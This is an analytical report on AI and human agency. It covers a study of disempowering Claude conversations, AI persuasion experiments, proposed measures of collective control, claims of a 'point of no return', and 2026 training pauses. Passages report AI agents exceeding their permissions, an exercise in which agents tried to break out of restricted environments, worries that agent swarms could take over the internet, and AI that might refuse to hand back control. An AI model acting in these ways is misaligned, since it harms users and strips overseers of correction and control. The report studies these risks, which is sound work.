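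Researchers can seldom tell what someone values from a single conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, or a user might repeatedly ask whether a partner is a bad person and accept Claude's answer. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

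Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common where personal values were at stake. It occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

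Some conversations also showed signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In a further 0.018 per cent, users had done something they apparently regretted, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

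Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also gave higher ratings where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but lower ones where they had acted against their values. People may thus notice when they have acted against their values but not when they have adopted a false belief. Training models on such ratings alone could make the problem worse. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's own models for scoring answers and found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies much.

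Among more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects can't fully explain the increase. However, the increase may reflect a change in who leaves ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

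The study does not compare people's decisions with those they would have made without AI. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have asked a friend, read a horoscope or decided alone, and any of these could have led to a worse decision. The study therefore shows that some people hand over personal judgements to AI and like doing so, but not that people's judgement has become less independent overall.

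### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested whether skilled humans could match AI's powers of persuasion and whether AI's effects soon wore off. If either were true, AI would be less of a threat to people's control over their own beliefs.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and researched them in advance. Some returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

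| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

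Speed explains much of the difference. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims generally changed more minds, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

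Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

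These results are strong evidence that AI can change opinions faster than people can in text conversations between strangers, but weaker evidence of lost agency. A person who changes their mind after hearing good reasons is using their judgement, although that is harder to say when true and false claims are equally persuasive. Participants were also paid and heard only one side at a time. If both sides of a campaign used equally persuasive AI, their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could then gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for.

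### Why these figures do not measure control

Anthropic's index measures who does the work, but not whether anyone can change its course. Two laboratories that each let AI lead 26 per cent of their research would get the same score, even if they differed in whether people could stop a project. At one, the director might be able to cancel it and have the agents stop for good. At the other, so much else might depend on the project that staff would have to restart it within a week.

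Delegation can increase a person's agency. In the study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised managers' output by about 86 per cent, a larger increase than for any grade of engineer, probably because it let people who had written little code contribute more. A manager who can build a working version of an idea without waiting for a team has more influence over the product, even if AI writes every line of code. The same change would look like a loss for humans if only automation were measured.

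People can also lose control without any change in employment figures. If an office kept all its clerks but nobody knew how to change its rules any more, the figures would stay the same.

The definition in *Who's in Charge?* is closer to agency, since it depends on whether people's beliefs and actions are their own. But Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave out people's wider capacities and circumstances, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as empowered. Everyone in a country could meet that standard even if the country could not reform its tax system.

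### How to measure collective agency

The missing measure is one of collective agency, and close votes offer a way to build it. Political scientists already compare places where a proposal won 51 per cent of the vote with places where it won 49 per cent, because such places are otherwise much alike. Let p₁ be the share of proposals in force a year after a narrow yes, and p₀ the share in force a year after a narrow no. Then

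collective agency = p₁ − p₀

If proposals are in force after 90 per cent of the yes votes and 20 per cent of the no votes, the score is 0.7. If they are in force 60 per cent of the time either way, the score is 0, because the votes made no difference. The delay of a year is important because without it, a government that introduced new rules and had to withdraw them a week later would count as a success.

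The measure would need many votes. A fall from 0.7 to 0.6 could easily be due to chance with 100 narrow results of each kind in each of two periods, but 400 of each would be enough to distinguish it from chance. Local councils, trade unions and shareholder meetings might together supply that many. Governments failed to carry out decisions long before AI existed, so researchers would also have to compare institutions that have delegated a great deal to AI with similar ones that haven't.

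Votes are too rare to test most delegated work, so organisations could also hold drills. They could pick an automated process at random, order a change to it or hand it back to staff for a few days, and record how long this takes and how much work gets done. They could also slip known mistakes into the work that people review, because counting reviews doesn't show whether reviewers can still tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

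OpenAI has published one example of the kind of record that would help. In August 2026, it restricted work on its most capable model, Astra. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing. The restriction had a large effect on which models OpenAI trained but very little on how much training it did. Anyone who wanted to slow AI development would need to know both effects.

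A high score on close votes could still hide a loss of agency. If councils stopped proposing changes that their computer systems couldn't handle, every proposal they passed might take effect. Researchers would therefore need to count the proposals that officials dropped as unworkable before a vote. Like the measures of an individual's power, the score takes people's wishes as given.

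## Whether there is a point of no return, and whether it has been passed

Drills and close votes could show how hard it is for people to take back decisions they have delegated. After a point of no return, they could not take them back. In 2025 and 2026, leaders of the AI industry wrote that people might soon lose control, or that the world had already passed an event horizon. To judge these claims, we need to know what people could not undo.

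### What people might be unable to reverse

Whether a change is reversible depends on who tries to reverse it, what losses they can bear and whose cooperation they need. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's consent. The members who voted for this could not later undo it. The Allied armies did, with terrible loss of life, and West Germans elected a free parliament in 1949.

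A claim about AI needs the same details to be testable. "Society can't go back" is too vague, but a government could test the claim that it couldn't return its tax office to human staff within two years, even if it spent a tenth of its budget and the software suppliers helped. It could start by trying in one region.

Technical knowledge is very hard to erase. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, but its engineers still knew how to build them. A company can delete its own copy of an AI model but not the copies that other people have downloaded. However, knowing how to do something doesn't force anyone to do it, so people can be unable to erase knowledge and still be fully in control.

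How dependent a country is on automation depends on how much it would cost to go back. Suppose that returning its benefits offices to human staff would cost 10 when automation begins, and that this cost rises by 30 per cent a year as experienced staff retire. If the country can spend at most 100, it loses the ability to go back after just under nine years. Nothing unusual happens on that day. If voters later prove willing to spend 200, the point of no return moves more than two years later. Its date therefore depends on future choices, as the position of a black hole's horizon depends on future events. But officials can estimate the cost every year and see the limit approaching.

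A loss of authority is different because someone or something resists its reversal. If the owners of an AI system, or the system itself, can refuse an order to hand back control, retraining staff will not be enough. Dependence can lead to a loss of authority, since a ministry that can't function without its supplier can't easily give that supplier orders.

### Altman's event horizon

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". As evidence, he cited AI systems that were smarter than people in many ways, the hundreds of millions of people who relied on ChatGPT, and scientists who said they had become two or three times as productive. He added that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, and that revenue from AI was paying for more data centres. This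 is evidence that AI was useful and improving quickly, but it doesn't show that nobody could stop its development.

Altman did not fully commit to any of the three claims that usually accompany the horizon metaphor. On prediction, he found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but he also forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. Mathematical results from 2026 suggest he was right, and a successful forecast is evidence against a limit on prediction. On comprehension, he expected that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable".

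He assumed that people would keep control. He proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, by which he meant making AI reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, within broad limits that society would set. His "event horizon" therefore seems to mean only that the takeoff has begun and will continue.

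Altman's essay is also in tension with itself. He wrote that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. If Kelly's objection to Kurzweil is right, the shape of such a curve cannot show that anyone has passed a special point on it.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Altman's essay. Altman had remarked that the world was less strange than he would have expected so close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the world would become strange once superintelligence was built, not when it was merely close. He also doubted Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything, because they can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they need to live. In chess, teams of people and computers could for a while beat computers playing alone, but eventually the people added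 nothing.

Mowshowitz objected most strongly to Altman's plan for keeping control. Altman gave no method for solving alignment. He also wanted users to have a lot of freedom and AI to act on what everyone collectively wanted, but he didn't explain who would settle conflicts between the two. Mowshowitz asked how spreading power widely would prevent gradual disempowerment.

This criticism concerns the weakest part of Altman's case. He expected some things to go badly wrong but thought that society would learn and adapt quickly. Learning and adapting help only if people can still correct their mistakes. Mowshowitz argued from what superintelligence would be able to do, and he agreed that nobody had built it yet, so he did not show that people can no longer correct them.

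### Musk and LeCun

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity. El Cronista reports that he was replying to a joke about the hypothesis by the commentator Liv Boeree, and that he named no model and presented no specific evidence. The day before, he had called the proof "yet another mind-blowing thing" achieved by superintelligence, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

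Musk claimed that a mind greater than human, the cause in Vinge's original thesis, now existed. He did not mention prediction, comprehension or control, and left readers to infer the consequences. A single proof is weak evidence for his claim, however hard the problem, because Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it to surpass people at every intellectual activity. According to NDTV, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had said only a month earlier that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away.

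Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk the same day. He pointed out that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry passengers.

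LeCun's examples are a good reason not to call current AI systems superhuman at everything. But they are weak evidence about whether humans can keep control of AI, because a system can be dangerous without being good at everything. For example, a program that cannot drive a car might still break into a power station's computers.

### Wang's warning against a handover

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a longer warning that weekend. He made two of the three claims, about comprehension and control, but placed both in the future. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his view that AI could accelerate nearly every field "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits or was a thousand times smarter than they were.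 He said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and called for technology that would give everyone more agency.

Wang's evidence was mostly a record of AI's progress in mathematics. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang began with December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did very well on a difficult competition for American school students. AI then became much better at programming, cybersecurity and working independently, and helped to produce the Riemann proof. Wang concluded that AI was now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacked only specialised knowledge, practical infrastructure and experiments. He thought AI would soon be able to automate AI research, because that research was less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

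The last step is uncertain. A proof checker can confirm a proof within minutes, but researchers may need months of experiments to find out whether an idea about AI works. Wang listed experimentation among the remaining gaps, and in models of economic growth such a gap can hold back the whole process. His argument about control is weaker still. He finds continued control hard to imagine, but that is no more evidence than the novelists' difficulty in imagining the future, which Vinge cited in 1983.

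Common Dreams described Wang's post as a warning about a "point of no return", but the phrase was the outlet's own. Wang had written that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences, which would make little sense if the outcome were already fixed. Prokerala's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports that Wang called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. The next day he repeated that "this path is not inevitable".

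Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed with the warning but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it. Fithian proposed that training of new frontier models stop immediately and that an international agreement be negotiated with China. Wang did say that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted all laboratories to use most of their computing to serve customers rather than to build self-improving AI.

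### Whether competition makes the event unavoidable

Vinge expected competition to defeat any attempt to stop superhuman AI. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning holds. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two versions of the game, and the other developer's are the same.

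| Developer's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
| Race, when most of the danger falls on others | 4 | 2 |
| Race, when the danger also falls on the racer | 2.5 | 2 |

In the first version, a developer that races alone gets 4. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it supports Vinge's claim.

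In the second version, racing alone pays only 2.5, because an accident or a loss of control would hurt the racer too. If both developers pause, neither gains by changing its mind, so mutual pausing is stable. But mutual racing is stable too, since a developer that pauses alone gets only 1. What each does depends on what it expects of the other. If *p* is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing is worthwhile when

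3*p* + (1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be greater than two-thirds. The developers could therefore race even though both would prefer to pause and neither would cheat on a pause it trusted.

Trust becomes harder as the number of competitors grows. Suppose that the pause fails for everyone if even one company keeps racing, and that each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word. With four companies, the chance that a company's three rivals all pause is about 73 per cent, which is just enough. Adding a fifth company lowers the chance to about 66 per cent, slightly below what is needed.

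The two versions also need different remedies. In the first, a developer would race even if it were certain its rival had paused, so an agreement needs a penalty for racing. Any penalty greater than 1 would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. In the second, inspections may be enough, because they can raise each developer's confidence that its rival has paused.

Repetition can also help in the first version. Suppose the developers choose again every month, and if one breaks the agreement, both race from then on. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first month and loses 1 in every later month, so it doesn't benefit from cheating if it values next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's. Repetition doesn't help if one month of racing alone gives a developer a permanent lead, because its rival could no longer punish it. A fast enough intelligence explosion could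 create such a lead.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control, and said that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing the whole field. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In the second game, that kind of knowledge moves developers from racing to pausing.

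Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He proposed three steps:

- companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's;
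- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments;
- democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Even Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Telling the Future. This was two months before he announced the singularity, so he evidently thought then that slowing down was still possible.

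UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes President Donald Trump as sceptical of the calls to slow AI development, and the Associated Press reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. His opposition made a legally binding pause in the United States less likely, but it does not show that the government is unable to slow down, and a later government could choose differently. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

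### The pauses of 2026

AI agents repeatedly exceeded their permissions during 2026, and OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, as Heath reported that August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

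OpenAI paused training again in September. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and said in October that they had not verified the company's repairs. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October.

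Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay allowed the company to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects continued, so its overall progress was probably delayed by less than six weeks.

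Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Earlier that month, METR had found that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. A fixed wait, even a short one, matters more as progress accelerates. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 16 weeks to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, infinitely many generations would fit into 32 weeks. With 14 days added to each, the first ten would take about 52 weeks, and no year could contain more than about 26 generations.

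Amodei recommended that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would reduce the maximum to between four and six generations a year. The wait would not limit how much each generation improved on the last. It currently binds only Anthropic, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

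On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman warned that AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a clearer warning about comprehension and control than anything in his 2025 essay. His call for limits also shows that he did not think people had already lost control.

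OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the figure. UA.News reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. That is a serious problem for an agreement between rivals, because each needs to know whether the others are complying.

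These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that people have lost control. OpenAI's staff stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and restarted when they chose to. But one company's ability to pause its own training briefly does not show that anyone could stop the whole industry for a year. OpenAI's August restrictions on its Astra models illustrate the difference, because other models took up most of the computing the restrictions freed.

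### Which game the companies are playing

The two games differ in whether a company would still race if it knew that its rivals had paused. The pressure described in "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't show which game developers are in, because a developer that pauses alone gets a payoff of only 1 in both. The endorsements of 12 September don't show it either, because in both games every developer does better if everyone pauses than if everyone races, and so has a reason to call for a general slowdown.

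Some evidence points to the second game, in which racing also endangers the racer. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet, which would harm AI companies along with everyone else. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Companies have reputations to protect, so their actions are better evidence than their statements. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", yet it paused without an agreement from its rivals.

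Strictly speaking, neither game predicts that a developer will pause alone when it expects its rivals to race. The companies may have thought that a short pause would do them little harm, or that continuing with insecure systems was more dangerous to them. Either belief would make racing less attractive than it is in the first game. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, gave a commercial reason to slow down: each new model costs far more to build than the last. But a company that can stop for 11 days may not be able to stop for two years.

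Other evidence supports the first game. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed slowing down, and his company could lose orders if laboratories trained fewer models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If he is right about those states, they would keep racing even if democracies paused. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks America's lead is large enough to make this concern manageable. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would still reject it, neither game describes his position, because he doesn't consider a full mutual pause the best outcome, though he might still consider slower development the best.

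The companies have also struggled to build the trust that the second game requires. OpenAI said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Outside evaluators could help, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Under competition law, a court might also treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

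For American companies considering short pauses, the evidence from 2026 fits the second game better than the first. For long pauses, and for rivalry between the United States and China, there is too little evidence to choose between them. Vinge's claim that competition makes the event unavoidable is therefore unproven. He could still be right about the outcome even if the second game is the real one, because companies that don't trust one another will race in that game too.

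### Signs that people could observe

Someone who says that society has crossed a horizon without noticing can fit both a normal year and a strange one into the claim. Probability theory explains why such observations don't help:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if crossed / chance of it if not crossed)

If an ordinary year is equally likely before and after the point of no return, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and seeing such a year doesn't change the odds that society has passed the point. Suppose instead that attempts to take back an automated service fail 80 per cent of the time after the point and 20 per cent before it. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that society had passed the point should raise that to about 31 per cent after one failure and 88 per cent after three, as long as the failures were independent.

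A success can be more informative than a failure. If people manage to take a decision back, they had not passed the point of no return for that decision. After a failure, someone could still argue that a richer or more determined group would have succeeded. Several signs would help to show whether control was becoming harder to restore:

- **Stopping:** authorised staff take longer to shut a system down, or have to restart it because too much depends on it.
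- **Substitution:** when one company pauses, its rivals or its own other models do the same work, so the field as a whole does not slow.
- **Cost of return:** each drill in which people take over from a machine costs more than the last or restores less of the service.
- **Monitoring:** people and their tools detect a smaller share of the harmful actions that testers deliberately plant. OpenAI says that its models have already become harder to monitor as their abilities have grown.
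- **Enforcement:** a company breaks a binding safety rule, and the authorities can neither punish it nor make it comply.
- **Unowned copies:** capable models run on computers where no company or government can find them and switch them off.

None of these signs would prove that society had passed a general point of no return. A city might be unable to run its hospitals without AI but still able to replace the system that manages its schools. Each sign needs a named institution, a date and a record of what people tried.

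Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay to its next model if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If it begins training despite failing its own standards, and explains that a rival has moved ahead, that would be limited evidence that competitive pressure had led it to act against its own judgement.
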